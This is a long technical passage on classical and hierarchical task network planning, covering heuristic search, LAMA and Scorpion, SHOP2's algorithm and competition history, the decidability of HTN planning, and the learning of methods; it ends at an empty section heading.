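Greedy best-first search uses only the heuristic. It keeps a queue of states it has reached but not yet explored, and always expands the one with the lowest $h$ by generating every state that one action can lead to. It often finds a plan quickly, but the plan can be far from optimal because the search ignores the actions already taken to reach each state.

A* takes past costs into account. For each state $n$ it computes

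$$f(n) = g(n) + h(n),$$

where $g(n)$ is the cost of the cheapest path found so far from the initial state to $n$, and it expands the state with the lowest $f$. It stops when the state it picks is a goal state.

If $h$ is admissible, meaning that $h(s) \leq h^*(s)$ for every state, A* returns an optimal plan. Suppose the cheapest plan costs 22 and A* is about to return one that costs 24. The end of the costlier plan is in the queue with $f = 24$, since an admissible heuristic has to be zero at a goal. The queue also contains some state $n$ on the cheapest plan, namely the first one that A* has not yet expanded at its lowest cost. For this state,

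$$f(n) = g(n) + h(n) \leq g(n) + h^*(n) = 22,$$

so A* would have picked $n$ before the goal state with $f = 24$. The same argument applies to every later state on the cheapest plan until A* reaches its end. With $h_{\text{add}}$ the argument breaks down, because its estimate for $n$ may be so high that A* returns the plan of cost 24 first.

Admissibility is awkward to prove directly, because it concerns all plans from all states. Pereira and colleagues, whose system LeanPlan has a language model write heuristics together with proofs, therefore use two conditions that one can check locally. A heuristic is goal-aware if $h(s) = 0$ for every goal state. It is consistent if an action $a$ leading from $s$ to $s'$ never lowers the estimate by more than its own cost $c(a)$:

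$$h(s) \leq c(a) + h(s').$$

Take any plan $a_1, \dots, a_n$ that leads from $s_0$ to a goal state $s_n$. Applying the inequality at every step gives

$$h(s_0) \leq c(a_1) + h(s_1) \leq c(a_1) + c(a_2) + h(s_2) \leq \dots \leq \sum_{i=1}^{n} c(a_i) + h(s_n),$$

and the last term is zero. The estimate at the start is thus no more than the cost of any plan, including the cheapest, so the heuristic is admissible.

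Weighted A* is a compromise between the two searches. It uses $f(n) = g(n) + W \cdot h(n)$ with a weight $W$ above 1, which makes it greedier than A*. If $h$ is admissible, the plan costs at most $W$ times the optimum. Bonet and Geffner used a weight of 5 in HSP2, the successor to HSP, but this limit didn't apply because their heuristic, $h_{\text{add}}$, is not admissible.

### Fast Downward and the planners built on it

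Fast Downward, Helmert's planner, won the classical track in 2004, and many other planners have since been built on its code. Its first program translates the PDDL into variables with several possible values. The parcel problem has five atoms, each true or false, which gives 32 combinations. Fast Downward replaces them with one variable for the truck's location (two values) and one for the parcel's (three values), leaving only the six combinations that make sense. A second program prepares data about how each variable can change, and a third does the search.

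LAMA, Richter and Westphal's satisficing planner, combines the landmark count with a version of the FF heuristic. Each heuristic has one queue for all states and another for states reached by helpful actions. LAMA takes states from the four queues in turn, so the search can still progress when one heuristic is stuck. After a greedy search finds a first plan, LAMA looks for lower-cost plans with weighted A*, lowering the weight each time. Each search restarts from the initial state. Otherwise the planner would mostly explore states near the goal it had just found, improving the end of the plan but keeping a bad beginning.

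Richter and Westphal's planner, LAMA, won in 2008 by a larger margin than they had expected. When they analyzed its components to find out why, they found that making the FF heuristic account for action costs had hurt performance, and that landmarks made up for much of the loss. LAMA is still the usual baseline. *The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025), for example, uses it as a reference.

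Scorpion finds optimal plans by running A* with estimates from abstractions, which are smaller versions of the problem that leave out some details and can be solved exactly. Suppose three parcels have to go from B to A, and each abstraction tracks the truck and one parcel. Each gives a cost of 4. The maximum, 4, never overestimates but is well below the true cost of 8, while the sum, 12, is too high because it counts the driving three times. Saturated cost partitioning (Seipp, Keller and Helmert, 2020, *Saturated Cost Partitioning for Optimal Classical Planning*) takes the abstractions in order and gives each one only the share of the action costs it needs to produce its estimates, leaving the rest for the next. The first abstraction uses the full cost of both drives and of loading and unloading its parcel, which makes 4. Driving is then free for the other two, so each adds 2. The total of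 8 equals the true cost in this example, and the method guarantees that the total never exceeds the true cost.

The order of the abstractions matters a great deal, so the planner in Seipp (2023), *Scorpion 2023*, spends up to 100 seconds collecting useful orders and takes the highest resulting estimate. This version came second in the optimal track of the 2023 competition, behind Ragnarok, a portfolio that includes Scorpion.

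Scorpion Maidu shares Scorpion's code but is meant for finding any plan, or finding one fast. It adds a search that prefers novel states (Corrêa, Francès and colleagues, 2023, *Scorpion Maidu*). A state is novel if it contains an atom, or a pair of atoms, that the search has not yet seen. This helps when the heuristic gives no guidance. Maidu clears its record of atoms and pairs whenever it makes progress, so that they can count as new again. For the satisficing track, it divides its time among 20 configurations.

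Corrêa and Seipp (2025), in *Alternation-Based Novelty Search*, first added the strongest existing novelty search to LAMA as a fifth queue, but the planner solved the same number of problems as before and took longer. A much simpler novelty queue worked better. The resulting planner, NOLAN, solved 204 of 360 problems from recent competitions with a five-minute limit, a modest gain over the 199 solved by LAMA, which dates from 2008.

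### How much planners have improved

The Planner Museum study can also be used to compare successive competitions. Lequen and colleagues ran only the best-placed planners from each competition, giving each planner 4 GiB of memory. The table shows the best result by any planner up to each year.

| Competition | Best planner so far | Problems solved | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | BlackBox | 42 | |
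| 2000 | Fast Forward | 537 | 495 |
| 2002–2006 | Fast Forward | 537 | 0 |
| 2008 | LAMA | 644 | 107 |
| 2011 | LAMA (new version) | 781 | 137 |
| 2014 | Mercury | 819 | 38 |
| 2018 | Saarplan | 926 | 107 |
| 2023 | Levitron | 953 | 27 |

The biggest jump by far came with FF in 2000. FF stayed ahead for eight years, and even Fast Downward, in its original form, solved only 379 problems. Between 2008 and 2023 the best result rose by about 21 problems a year, but by only five a year after 2018. These numbers probably understate the progress, since each additional problem tends to be much harder than the last. But some of the recent gains come from combining existing planners. Levitron, for instance, combines Maidu, which solved 895 problems on its own, with Powerlifted, which searches without grounding the problem first.

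Lequen and colleagues removed action costs from the benchmarks, which was the fairest way to treat the older planners, but their results can't show whether plan costs have fallen. As on Scanalyzer, an old planner still leads on Satellite, a domain from 2002. SimPlanner, from the same year, solves roughly twice as many Satellite problems as recent planners do.

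## What is hierarchical task network planning, and how does SHOP2 work?

A hierarchical task network (HTN) planner gets much of its guidance from a person, who writes down how people normally do the tasks being planned, whereas FF, LAMA and Scorpion derive all their guidance from the domain file. The best-known HTN planner is SHOP2, which Dana Nau's group at the University of Maryland built around 2001.

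### Tasks instead of goals

An HTN planner looks for a way to carry out a task, such as "deliver parcel 1 to depot A", using procedures from its domain description, whereas a classical planner looks for actions that lead to a state in which the goal holds.

Performing a task can differ from reaching a goal state. Suppose truck 1 is at A and a mechanic wants it to make a test drive to B and back. The truck ends up where it started, so the classical goal "truck 1 is at A" already holds and the empty plan solves the problem. An HTN description would include a "test-drive" task whose recipe has two drives, so every plan for the task would contain both. PDDL could produce the same result with extra facts that record each leg of the trip, but the recipe is a more natural way to write it.

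Recipes also reduce the search. In a 2007 article on trends in planning, Nau gives the example of planning a trip from the University of Maryland to a research centre in Toulouse. If the actions include walking, cycling, taxis, trains and flights, and any city in the world can be a stop, a planner without guidance may first build plans that start by walking to Baltimore and cycling to Philadelphia. An HTN description might have just two recipes. The one for long distances is to buy a ticket, travel to the local airport, fly, and travel on from the other airport. The one for short distances is to get a taxi, ride in it and pay the driver. The planner then considers only trips that fit these recipes.

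### Task networks, methods and solutions

HTN planning uses the same states and actions as classical planning but adds tasks and task networks, defined here following Georgievski and Aiello (2014), *An Overview of Hierarchical Task Network Planning*. A primitive task is a single action, such as driving truck 1 from A to B. A compound task, such as delivering a parcel, must first be split into subtasks. A task network is a pair $(T, \prec)$, where $T$ is a set of tasks and $\prec$ specifies which of them must come before which others. The order can be partial, so some pairs of tasks may have no fixed order.

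A method is a recipe for one kind of compound task. It has three parts: the task $c(m)$ it is for, a precondition $\mathrm{pre}(m)$ that must hold in the current state, and a task network $(T_m, \prec_m)$ of subtasks. Applying the method to a task $t$ replaces $t$ with the subtasks:

$$T' = (T \setminus \{t\}) \cup T_m.$$

When the subtasks replace $t$, every task that had to come before $t$ must now come before all of them, and every task that had to come after $t$ must come after all of them.

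An HTN planning problem consists of an initial state, an initial task network, and a domain with actions and methods. A solution is a sequence of actions that can be executed in order from the initial state and that results from using the methods to break the initial tasks down until only primitive ones remain. A sequence that reaches the desired state is therefore not a solution if the methods cannot produce that sequence.

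For the delivery domain, two methods are enough. The notation is that of the planner's main description, *SHOP2* by Nau, Au and colleagues, which appeared in 2003:

```
(:method (deliver ?p ?dest)
  ((parcel-at ?p ?from) (truck-at ?t ?place))
  (:ordered (get-to ?t ?from)
            (!load ?p ?t ?from)
            (get-to ?t ?dest)
            (!unload ?p ?t ?dest)))

(:method (get-to ?t ?x)
  ((truck-at ?t ?x))
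  ()
  ((truck-at ?t ?y))
  ((!drive ?t ?y ?x)))
```

The first line of each method gives its task. In `deliver`, the second line is the precondition, which looks up where the parcel is and finds a truck. The subtasks follow, and `:ordered` means they must happen in the order listed. An exclamation mark indicates a primitive task. Each primitive task has a SHOP2 operator, the equivalent of a PDDL action.

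The `get-to` method has two cases, which work like "if" and "else". If the truck is already at the place, there are no subtasks. Otherwise, the truck drives there. The first case later allows one trip to serve two parcels.

### From NOAH to SHOP

Hierarchical planning is nearly as old as STRIPS. Earl Sacerdoti's NOAH introduced the idea in 1975, and Austin Tate's Nonlin followed a year later. SIPE and O-Plan both date from 1984. Researchers in this tradition worked mostly on practical problems, including production lines, logistics and spacecraft.

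These early planners left the order of steps open for as long as possible, so they had to check for steps that interfere with one another. For example, if one part of a plan unloads a box at depot B and another drives the truck on to C, driving first would prevent the unloading, which needs the truck to be at B. NOAH kept a table of the facts that several tasks affect, and here it would put the unloading first. It never went back on a choice, whereas Nonlin recorded alternatives that it could return to. Leaving the order open also made it hard to tell whether a fact held at a given point in the plan, so Nonlin's check for a fact could return yes, no or maybe.

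Each of these systems defined tasks in its own way, and the literature described the systems vaguely. In 1994 Kutluhan Erol, James Hendler and Nau gave HTN planning a formal semantics and introduced a planner called UMCP. They also showed that HTN planning can express some problems that classical planning cannot.

SHOP grew out of special-purpose planners that Nau's group had written for manufacturing and for the card game bridge. The bridge planner helped the program Bridge Baron win the 1997 world championship of computer bridge. According to Nau, Smith and Erol, in *Control Strategies in HTN Planning*, the methods of most AI planners did not suit these applications, so the group developed a strategy that expands tasks in the order in which they will be carried out. Nau, Cao and colleagues (1999), in *SHOP*, turned this strategy into a planner for any domain. SHOP ran orders of magnitude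 faster than Blackbox, which used no hand-written knowledge, and several times as fast as TLPlan, which used hand-written control rules, even though SHOP was written in Lisp and the other two in C.

SHOP insisted on a fixed order for the tasks in a problem and for the subtasks in every method. SHOP2 dropped that restriction.

### The algorithm

SHOP2 starts with the initial state, the initial tasks and an empty plan. It then repeats the following steps.

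1. If no tasks remain, return the plan.
2. Choose a task that does not have to wait for any other remaining task.
3. If the task is primitive, find a matching action whose preconditions hold in the current state. Apply it to the state, add it to the end of the plan and remove the task.
4. If the task is compound, find a method for it whose precondition holds in the current state, and replace the task with the method's subtasks. The next task chosen in step 2 must then be one of these subtasks, unless the method has none.
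5. If step 3 or 4 finds nothing suitable, go back to the latest choice that still has an untried option and take that option. If there is none, report failure.

SHOP2 may have to choose among several tasks, several methods for a task, and several ways to fill in a method's variables, for instance with different trucks. It searches depth first, following one option as far as it can before trying the next.

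The rule at the end of step 4 makes SHOP2 continue down to a method's first action before working on any other task, so that the method's precondition is true immediately before that action. Nau and colleagues describe a method that looks for a free truck and then, as its first action, reserves it. If SHOP2 could turn to another delivery between the check and the reservation, both deliveries might pick the same truck.

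For the single parcel, the initial network contains one task, `(deliver parcel1 a)`. The parcel is at B and the truck at A, so the method applies and gives four subtasks. The first, `(get-to truck1 b)`, becomes a drive from A to B, since the truck isn't at B yet. SHOP2 applies the drive and then the loading. The second `get-to` becomes a drive back to A, and the unloading finishes the plan. A classical planner finds the same four steps, but SHOP2 finds them without exploring alternatives or using a heuristic.

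The drawback is that SHOP2 can deliver a parcel only in the ways its methods describe. If the parcel starts in the truck, a classical planner will have the truck unload it at A. SHOP2 will report failure, because the `deliver` method requires the parcel to be at some place and there is no other method. The person writing the domain has to anticipate this case and add a method for it. If the parcel starts at A, the methods as written make the truck load it and unload it again.

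Nau and colleagues describe the planning procedure as sound and complete for a large class of problems, meaning that if the methods and operators can generate a solution, the procedure will find a correct plan. This assumes that the search eventually tries the right options, which a depth-first search may not do. In *Hierarchical Planning in the IPC*, Behnke, Höller and colleagues give a very similar delivery domain for places without direct roads between them. One of its methods reaches a place by first getting to some intermediate place, which is again a `get-to` task. A depth-first planner that always tried this method first would keep adding intermediate stops and never get to an action. People who write SHOP2 domains therefore have to think about the order in which the planner will try the options, much as a programmer does.

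### Two parcels, one trip

Now suppose two parcels are at B and both have to go to A. The initial network contains `(deliver parcel1 a)` and `(deliver parcel2 a)`.

If the two tasks have a fixed order, as SHOP requires, the truck finishes the first delivery before starting the second. It drives to B, loads, drives back and unloads, and then does it all again, which makes eight actions. If the tasks have no order, SHOP2 can switch between them:

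| Delivery | Subtask | Action added to the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Parcel 1 | `get-to truck1 b` | `drive truck1 a b` |
| Parcel 1 | load | `load parcel1 truck1 b` |
| Parcel 2 | `get-to truck1 b` | none, the truck is already there |
| Parcel 2 | load | `load parcel2 truck1 b` |
| Parcel 1 | `get-to truck1 a` | `drive truck1 b a` |
| Parcel 1 | unload | `unload parcel1 truck1 a` |
| Parcel 2 | `get-to truck1 a` | none, the truck is already there |
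| Parcel 2 | unload | `unload parcel2 truck1 a` |

This plan has six actions. For $n$ parcels, the strict order takes $4n$ actions and the best interleaving takes $2n + 2$, so ten parcels take 40 and 22 actions, respectively.

Leaving the order open makes the six-action plan possible, but SHOP2 won't necessarily find it first. A search that always continued with the first task on its list would still return the eight-action plan. SHOP2 therefore offers an optional branch-and-bound search, which keeps looking after the first plan, abandons any partial plan whose cost has already reached that of the best complete one, and returns the lowest-cost plan it finds.

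Interleaving can also make a step fail. If parcel 2 were at a third depot, C, the planner might send the truck to B for parcel 1, then on to C for parcel 2 before loading parcel 1. Parcel 1's `get-to` task is then finished but the truck has left, so the loading fails and SHOP2 has to backtrack. The domain author can prevent this by writing `:immediate` before the load, which stops the planner from putting any step between the drive and the loading.

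With SHOP, the only way to get the shorter plan is to write extra methods that deal with several parcels together. SHOP2's developers compared the two planners on 110 random logistics problems. SHOP needed 50 methods and SHOP2 needed 10, and SHOP2 planned about four times as fast, though its plans were slightly longer. In Blocksworld, however, the SHOP2 description was 44% larger than SHOP's, and planning took 2.4 times as long on average. Deliveries are largely independent of one another, so methods for a single parcel are mostly enough, whereas moving one block sensibly requires looking at the whole arrangement.

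### Always knowing the current state

SHOP2 adds actions to the plan in the order they will be executed, which Nau's group calls ordered task decomposition. *SHOP (Simple Hierarchical Ordered Planner)* (Nau, 1998) explains that by the time the planner comes to a task, it has already planned everything that precedes it. It therefore knows the exact state at that point and, unlike Nonlin, never gets the answer "maybe" when it checks whether a condition holds.

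A precondition is then just a question about a known state, and the author can use almost any kind of computation to answer it. SHOP2 allows three kinds that early PDDL planners mostly lacked. One is axioms, the rules that PDDL calls derived predicates. This axiom defines when a truck can reach a place on the fuel it has:

```
(:- (can-reach ?t ?x)
    ((truck-at ?t ?y) (distance ?y ?x ?d)
     (fuel ?t ?f) (eval (>= ?f ?d))))
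```

The last condition is of the second kind, ordinary arithmetic. *Applications of SHOP and SHOP2* (Nau, Au and colleagues, 2004) gives an example in which a traveller with $20 wants to go to a park eight miles away. The walking method applies only up to two miles. The taxi method requires enough cash for the fare, which is $1.50 plus 50 cents a mile. The fare is $5.50, so the method applies and the traveller arrives with $14.50. The third kind is a call to an outside program. At the 2002 competition, SHOP2 used an existing library to compute shortest paths, which was faster than finding them with methods.

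Classical planners that search forward from the initial state, such as FF, also track the current state. But their heuristics come from analysing the actions' preconditions and effects, and they can't analyse a precondition that calls an outside program. SHOP2 avoids this problem because it doesn't use such a heuristic. Instead, its search is guided by the methods and by a construct called `:sort-by`, which sets the order in which it tries matches, for example nearest truck first.

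SHOP2 has no built-in notion of duration, but it could take part in the competition's temporal tracks by keeping track of time in the state. For each fact that can change, the state records when an action last changed it and when an action last relied on it. An action that relies on a fact cannot start before the last change to it, and an action that changes a fact must also wait for every action that relied on it to finish. An aircraft can therefore refuel while passengers board, since both actions only need the plane to stay where it is, but it can't take off until both are finished.

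### The 2002 competition

Three of the fourteen planners in the 2002 International Planning Competition used knowledge that their teams had written by hand for each domain. SHOP2 used methods, while TLPlan and TALplanner used control rules, which mark states as bad so that the search avoids them. For example, a rule might forbid picking up a container unless something in its pile has to move. The table gives the results that Long and Fox report for these three planners and the strongest automatic ones.

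| Planner | Hand-written knowledge | Problems attempted | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHOP2 | Methods | 904 | 899 |
| TLPlan | Control rules | 894 | 894 |
| TALplanner | Control rules | 610 | 610 |
| LPG | None | 428 | 372 |
| MIPS | None | 508 | 331 |
| FF | None | 284 | 237 |

SHOP2 solved more problems than any other entrant and was the only one of the three planners with hand-written knowledge to attempt all 904 problems available to them. It received one of the two awards for "distinguished performance", while two other planners received awards for "distinguished performance of the first order". The organisers awarded TLPlan the prize for the best planner with hand-written knowledge. TLPlan very quickly solved every problem it attempted. According to Nau and colleagues, SHOP2 was generally slower than the other two, and none of the three consistently produced the best plans.

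The gap between the two groups was widest where the stated goals captured little of what the organisers wanted. In one set of satellite problems, the goals were almost trivial, such as pointing each satellite at a certain target by the end, but plans were scored by the amount of data collected along the way. FF reached the goals with short plans and collected nothing. SHOP2 and TLPlan collected far more than any automatic planner, because the people who wrote their domain knowledge understood that the aim was to collect data.

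The two groups' totals are not directly comparable because the groups faced different problems. Automatic planners had 508 problems, while planners with hand-written knowledge had 904, including many large ones that the organisers had added specially. FF also tried 76 of the large problems and solved 70, so hand-written knowledge was not always necessary even at that size.

Writing SHOP2's methods took a lot of work. The organisers released the problems over two months, during which the teams had to study each domain and then write and test their knowledge. One competitor told Long and Fox that the results would have been much worse with less time. Nau and colleagues put so much effort into their methods that branch-and-bound search added almost nothing, so they left it off in the official trials. A planner whose algorithm is proven sound can still return wrong plans if the domain description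 contains mistakes. At the 2000 competition, SHOP's team wrote two of its domains incorrectly and the planner returned wrong plans, so the judges disqualified it from those domains. For SHOP2, the team wrote a program to translate PDDL actions automatically, then added the methods by hand.

A domain can also be harder to write in PDDL than as an HTN. For the 2002 competition, the Maryland group wrote a detailed transport domain called UM-Translog-2. It was fairly easy to write as an HTN domain, but it took several months to work out how to express it in PDDL for the other competitors.

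### The charge of cheating

Long and Fox saw no way to separate a planner's merits from those of the knowledge its team had supplied. McDermott, whose own principle for PDDL was "physics, not advice", proposed an HTN track for the competition in a talk at ICAPS 2005. Several people in the audience objected that using domain knowledge amounted to "cheating".

Nau calls this a cultural bias and reports that it puzzles researchers in engineering and operations research, who see no reason to ignore what they know about a problem. He accepts that the bias was once useful, because planning began as a study of intelligent behaviour in general and close ties to any one application would have made that study harder. He thinks the field no longer needed the bias by 2007.

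The objection is a good one if a contest is meant to find the better search algorithm. Behnke and colleagues argue that if each team wrote its own methods, the contest would measure "the ingenuity of the modeller". They propose giving every HTN planner the same methods, and the competition's HTN tracks have worked that way. The objection matters less to someone who runs a depot and wants good plans from any source. That person needs to know whether the methods are worth the effort of writing them, which Long and Fox had been unable to measure.

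Teams had stopped entering planners with hand-written knowledge anyway. According to Nau, writing all the domain knowledge was too much trouble except to make a point, and the teams behind SHOP2, TLPlan and TALplanner felt they had made their point in 2002.

### What people used SHOP and SHOP2 for

Both planners were free and open source. *Applications of SHOP and SHOP2* describes more than a dozen projects, based on information from their users. The accounts describe what the systems were for but contain little about how well they worked.

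The US Naval Research Laboratory used SHOP in HICAP, a tool for planning the evacuation of people in danger. Because people can die if a plan is flawed, a human expert stays in charge, edits the tasks and asks the software to fill in parts of the plan. Standing procedures cover only part of what the expert needs. SHOP handles that part, and a second program retrieves fragments of earlier evacuation plans. Either program can call on the other to break a task into subtasks.

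The company SIFT used a modified SHOP2 to control several unmanned aircraft. Its "Playbook" system is for people who are short of time and not trained as operators. They request a reconnaissance mission in a brief, general command, as they might instruct a subordinate, and SHOP2 turns the command into specific steps for the aircraft. When this work was reported, the system was flying simulated aircraft through the same interface that controlled real ones.

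A third project, at the University of Maryland, combined web services, such as programs for booking travel. The services came with descriptions in a standard language that already broke complex processes into simpler ones. The researchers wrote an algorithm that translates these descriptions into SHOP2 methods and operators, so nobody had to write them specially for the planner.

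## What became of hierarchical planning after SHOP2?

SHOP2 stayed in use and has a direct successor, SHOP3. Friedman, Goldman and colleagues (2020), in *Provenance-Based Assessment of Plans in Context*, describe SHOP3 as SHOP2 with modernised code and a more efficient search engine. Their company, SIFT, has used SHOP2 for cyber security and for planning experiments in synthetic biology. They extended SHOP3 to record which methods, earlier actions and data each step of a plan depends on. In their example, a drone and a rover can both photograph the same target, but the rover's route depends on a terrain map that the user has rated at only 0.2 for confidence. The user can therefore see that the rover's part of the plan is less reliable. Nau wrote Pyhop, a very small planner in Python that uses SHOP's algorithm but none of its Lisp code, and whose methods are ordinary Python functions.

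Most HTN research after SHOP2 had a different aim. Researchers wanted HTN planners that would work well with anybody's methods, just as classical planners work with any PDDL domain, without the author having to tune those methods to one program. Results from 1994 limit how far this aim can be achieved.

### Why HTN planning is undecidable

Erol, Hendler and Nau proved in *Complexity Results for HTN Planning* (1994) that no program can always tell whether an HTN problem has a solution. Their proof uses context-free grammars, which are sets of rules for rewriting symbols. For example, the rules "replace S with a S b" and "replace S with a b" produce the strings ab, aabb, aaabbb and so on. Methods replace compound tasks in the same way, and actions correspond to the letters of the finished string.

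It was already known that no program can always decide whether two grammars have a string in common. Erol and colleagues turn this question into a planning problem. The initial network has one compound task for each grammar, with no fixed order between the two, so their actions can interleave. An atom called `turn` forces the actions to alternate. When the first grammar's task contributes the letter a, its action adds an atom $p_a$. The next action has to come from the second grammar's task, and the only one possible is its own action for a, which requires $p_a$ and deletes it. The two tasks thus have to spell the same string, letter by letter. If the second grammar produces ab, abab, ababab and so on, the only string the two share is ab, and the only plan is

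$$a_1,\ a_2,\ b_1,\ b_2$$

followed by a final action that checks whose turn it is.

This is surprising because the problem has only a handful of states. In classical planning, a plan that visits a state twice contains a loop that can be removed, so a planner only needs to check plans up to a certain length. In HTN planning, the methods may require the loop, as in the test drive to B and back, and there is no general limit on the length of the shortest solution. As in numeric planning, a systematic search will find a solution if one exists but may run forever if none does.

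The proof works even if every method has at most two subtasks in a fixed order, as long as the initial tasks can interleave. If the initial tasks have a fixed order too, the problem becomes decidable. Each task then runs from start to finish before the next one begins, so all that matters about a task $t$ is which states it can lead to from which. Let $R(t)$ be the set of pairs $(s, s')$ such that $t$ can lead from $s$ to $s'$. If a method splits $t$ into $t_1$ followed by $t_2$, then

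$$(s, s'') \in R(t_1) \ \text{and} \ (s'', s') \in R(t_2) \ \Rightarrow \ (s, s') \in R(t).$$

A program can start with the actions, apply this rule until it adds nothing new, and then look up the answer. It always finishes, because $n$ atoms allow at most $2^n \times 2^n$ pairs of states for each task. The parcel problem has six reachable states, so it has 36 pairs for each task. The time needed can still grow exponentially with the number of atoms.

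Geier and Bercher (2011), in *On the Decidability of HTN Planning with Task Insertion*, list other restrictions that have the same effect. One is to ban recursion, so that no task can lead back to itself. Another is to let the planner insert actions that no method asked for. Recursion then becomes unnecessary, since the planner can cut out a repeated stretch of the hierarchy and insert whichever of its actions it still needs. If $b$ is the largest number of subtasks in a method, $C$ the set of compound tasks and $V$ the set of atoms, any solvable problem has a solution with at most

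$$b^{|C|}\,(2^{|V|} + 1)$$

actions. Insertion would also help when a method is missing. When the parcel starts in the truck, a case that defeated SHOP2, a planner with insertion could unload it first, after which the `deliver` method applies (and has the truck load it and unload it again). The price is that methods can no longer rule anything out. They specify what a plan must contain, whereas ordinary HTN methods also determine what it must not contain.

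### What methods can express

The same link with grammars shows that HTN planning can describe sets of plans that classical planning cannot. The solutions to a classical problem always form a regular language, a set that a finite-state machine can recognise, because the problem's states can serve as the machine's states. The solutions to an HTN problem can form any context-free language, or the intersection of two context-free languages.

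Suppose a mechanic wants to test a truck by driving it some number of laps clockwise and then the same number anticlockwise. Two HTN methods are enough to define this test. The first is one lap clockwise, then the test again, then one lap anticlockwise. The second is one lap clockwise followed by one lap anticlockwise. The truck ends every lap where it started, so the state doesn't show how many laps it has driven. A classical domain could add atoms to count laps, but a fixed set of atoms can only count up to some limit.

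Erol and colleagues used this result against researchers who regarded HTNs as a mere "efficiency hack". They were right about the theory, though many practical tasks have an obvious limit on plan length and don't need the extra power. Höller, Behnke and colleagues later found an upper bound in *Language Classification of Hierarchical Planning Problems*, showing that the plans always form a context-sensitive language, a wider class than the context-free ones.

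### Learning methods from examples

Someone still has to write the methods, and Langley calls this work tedious, expensive and error-prone in *Learning Hierarchical Task Knowledge for Planning*. Since the early 2000s, researchers have therefore tried to build programs that learn methods from example plans. Such a program has to find the hierarchy in a plan, decide which parts are ways of doing the same task, and work out when each method applies. Langley considers the last step the hardest.

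HTN-MAKER, the best-known learner, avoids much of the second difficulty by asking a person to define the tasks. A definition gives a task's preconditions and effects, for instance that "deliver" ends with the parcel at its destination, but not how to do it. Hogg (2007), in *From Task Definitions and Plan Traces to HTN Methods*, explains the algorithm. It steps through a plan until a task's effects hold, then learns a method from the last action, another from the last two, and so on. To find the preconditions, it works backwards through the actions and collects whatever had to be true beforehand. Each new method reuses the previous one as a subtask. From the four-step parcel plan it would learn these methods:

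| Actions covered | Method applies if | Subtasks |
|---|---|---|
| Step 4 | parcel in truck, truck at destination | unload |
| Steps 3–4 | parcel in truck, truck anywhere | drive to destination, deliver |
| Steps 2–4 | parcel and truck at the same place | load, deliver |
| Steps 1–4 | parcel at a place, truck anywhere | drive to the parcel, deliver |

These methods cover the parcel that starts in the truck, which the hand-written method missed. They also allow infinite recursion, a problem that Hogg reports. The last method applies even if the truck is already at the parcel's location, because the domain allows a drive from B to B. A depth-first planner that tried this method first would keep adding that drive to its plan forever. Hogg also complained that the algorithm learned far too many methods. In 2007, its good results on deliveries did not carry over to domains such as Blocksworld.

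Hogg, Muñoz-Avila and Kuter (2008) reported in *HTN-MAKER* that the learned methods came to cover nearly every problem in three standard domains. Hogg (2011) found in *Learning Hierarchical Task Networks From Traces and Semantically Annotated Tasks* that planning with learned methods was much faster than planning without a hierarchy in four of five deterministic domains. Another system, HDL, learns complete methods from an expert's plans. Ilghami, Nau and Munoz-Avila (2006) reported in *Learning to do HTN planning* that it usually needed no more than about 200 plans.

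CurricuLAMA removes the need for a person to define the tasks. In *Automatically Learning HTN Methods from Landmarks*, Li, Nau and colleagues (2024) turn each landmark of a training problem into a task, use a classical planner to find a plan that reaches the landmarks one after another, and learn from short stretches of the plan before longer ones. They trained on up to 150 problems in each of five domains and tested on 50 others. CurricuLAMA's methods solved about as many test problems as HTN-MAKER's, with an extra 0.2 to 0.8 seconds of computation per training problem. However, the problems were very small, with five blocks in Blocksworld, and one package and three cities in Logistics. In three domains, both learners' number of methods and planning time were still rising after 150 examples. Because a classical planner produced the training plans, the experiment doesn't show that the methods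 would help on problems that such a planner can't solve.

Langley concludes that, after two decades, learning has not replaced writing methods by hand. He attributes this partly to the success of classical planners, which made the effort seem unnecessary. *Online Learning of HTN Methods for integrated LLM-HTN Planning* (Xu and Muñoz-Avila, 2025) describes a newer approach, which uses a language model to supply the missing step when no method applies.

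### HDDL, a common language

By the late 2010s there were several HTN planners that did not depend on hand-tuned methods, but almost every one had its own input language. Nobody could write a domain once and see which planner handled it best. Höller, Behnke and colleagues (2020), in *HDDL*, therefore extended PDDL with tasks and methods. The `deliver` recipe looks like this in HDDL:

```
(:task deliver :parameters (?p - parcel ?dest - place))

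(:method m-deliver
  :parameters (?p - parcel ?t - truck ?from ?dest - place)
  :task (deliver ?p ?dest)
  :precondition (parcel-at ?p ?from)
  :ordered-subtasks (and
    (get-to ?t ?from)
    (load ?p ?t ?from)
    (get-to ?t ?dest)
    (unload ?p ?t ?dest)))
```

HDDL uses the same actions, types and predicates as the PDDL domain. Unlike in SHOP2, the author declares each compound task and gives every variable a type. In some older languages, if the author forgot to define an action, the planner treated it as a compound task and accepted the domain as valid. In HDDL, a planner can report the mistake.

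HDDL can also describe orderings that SHOP2 can't. SHOP2 builds an order by nesting "ordered" and "unordered" groups. If truck 1 may leave only after jobs 1 and 2, and truck 2 only after jobs 2 and 3, no nesting expresses exactly that order, but an HDDL method can list the four constraints. However, the first version of HDDL builds on plain STRIPS and leaves out the arithmetic and calls to outside programs that made SHOP2 useful in practice.

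### How PANDA gets a heuristic

A planner whose methods aren't hand-tuned needs another way to choose between them. PANDA, a family of planners that began at Ulm University, uses heuristics from classical planning. *On Guiding Search in HTN Planning with Classical Planning Heuristics*, by Höller, Bercher and colleagues, describes the approach. Like SHOP2, the planner works forwards, so each point in its search consists of the current state and the remaining tasks. Classical heuristics can handle the state but not the remaining tasks.

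PANDA builds a classical planning problem with an atom for every task, meaning "this task is done". Each action adds its own atom along with its usual effects. Each method becomes an extra action that requires the atoms of all its subtasks and adds the atom of the compound task. The goal is to have the atoms for all the remaining tasks. Solving this problem assembles the hierarchy from the bottom up, and a heuristic such as FF can estimate the cost of reaching the goal.

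For the test drive, the ordinary goal "truck 1 is at A" already holds, so a classical heuristic would return zero. In PANDA's version, reaching the goal atom takes both drives, so the estimate is two.

The translation ignores the order of the tasks and lets one action serve several of them. For example, a truck at A needs eight actions to bring two parcels from B to A strictly one after the other. The heuristic counts one drive to B, two loads and two unloads, which gives an estimate of five if the extra actions for methods are left out. As in the delete relaxation, the truck is still treated as being at A after it leaves, so it needs no return trip. The estimate gets worse as the list of ordered deliveries grows.

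### The competitions of 2020 and 2023

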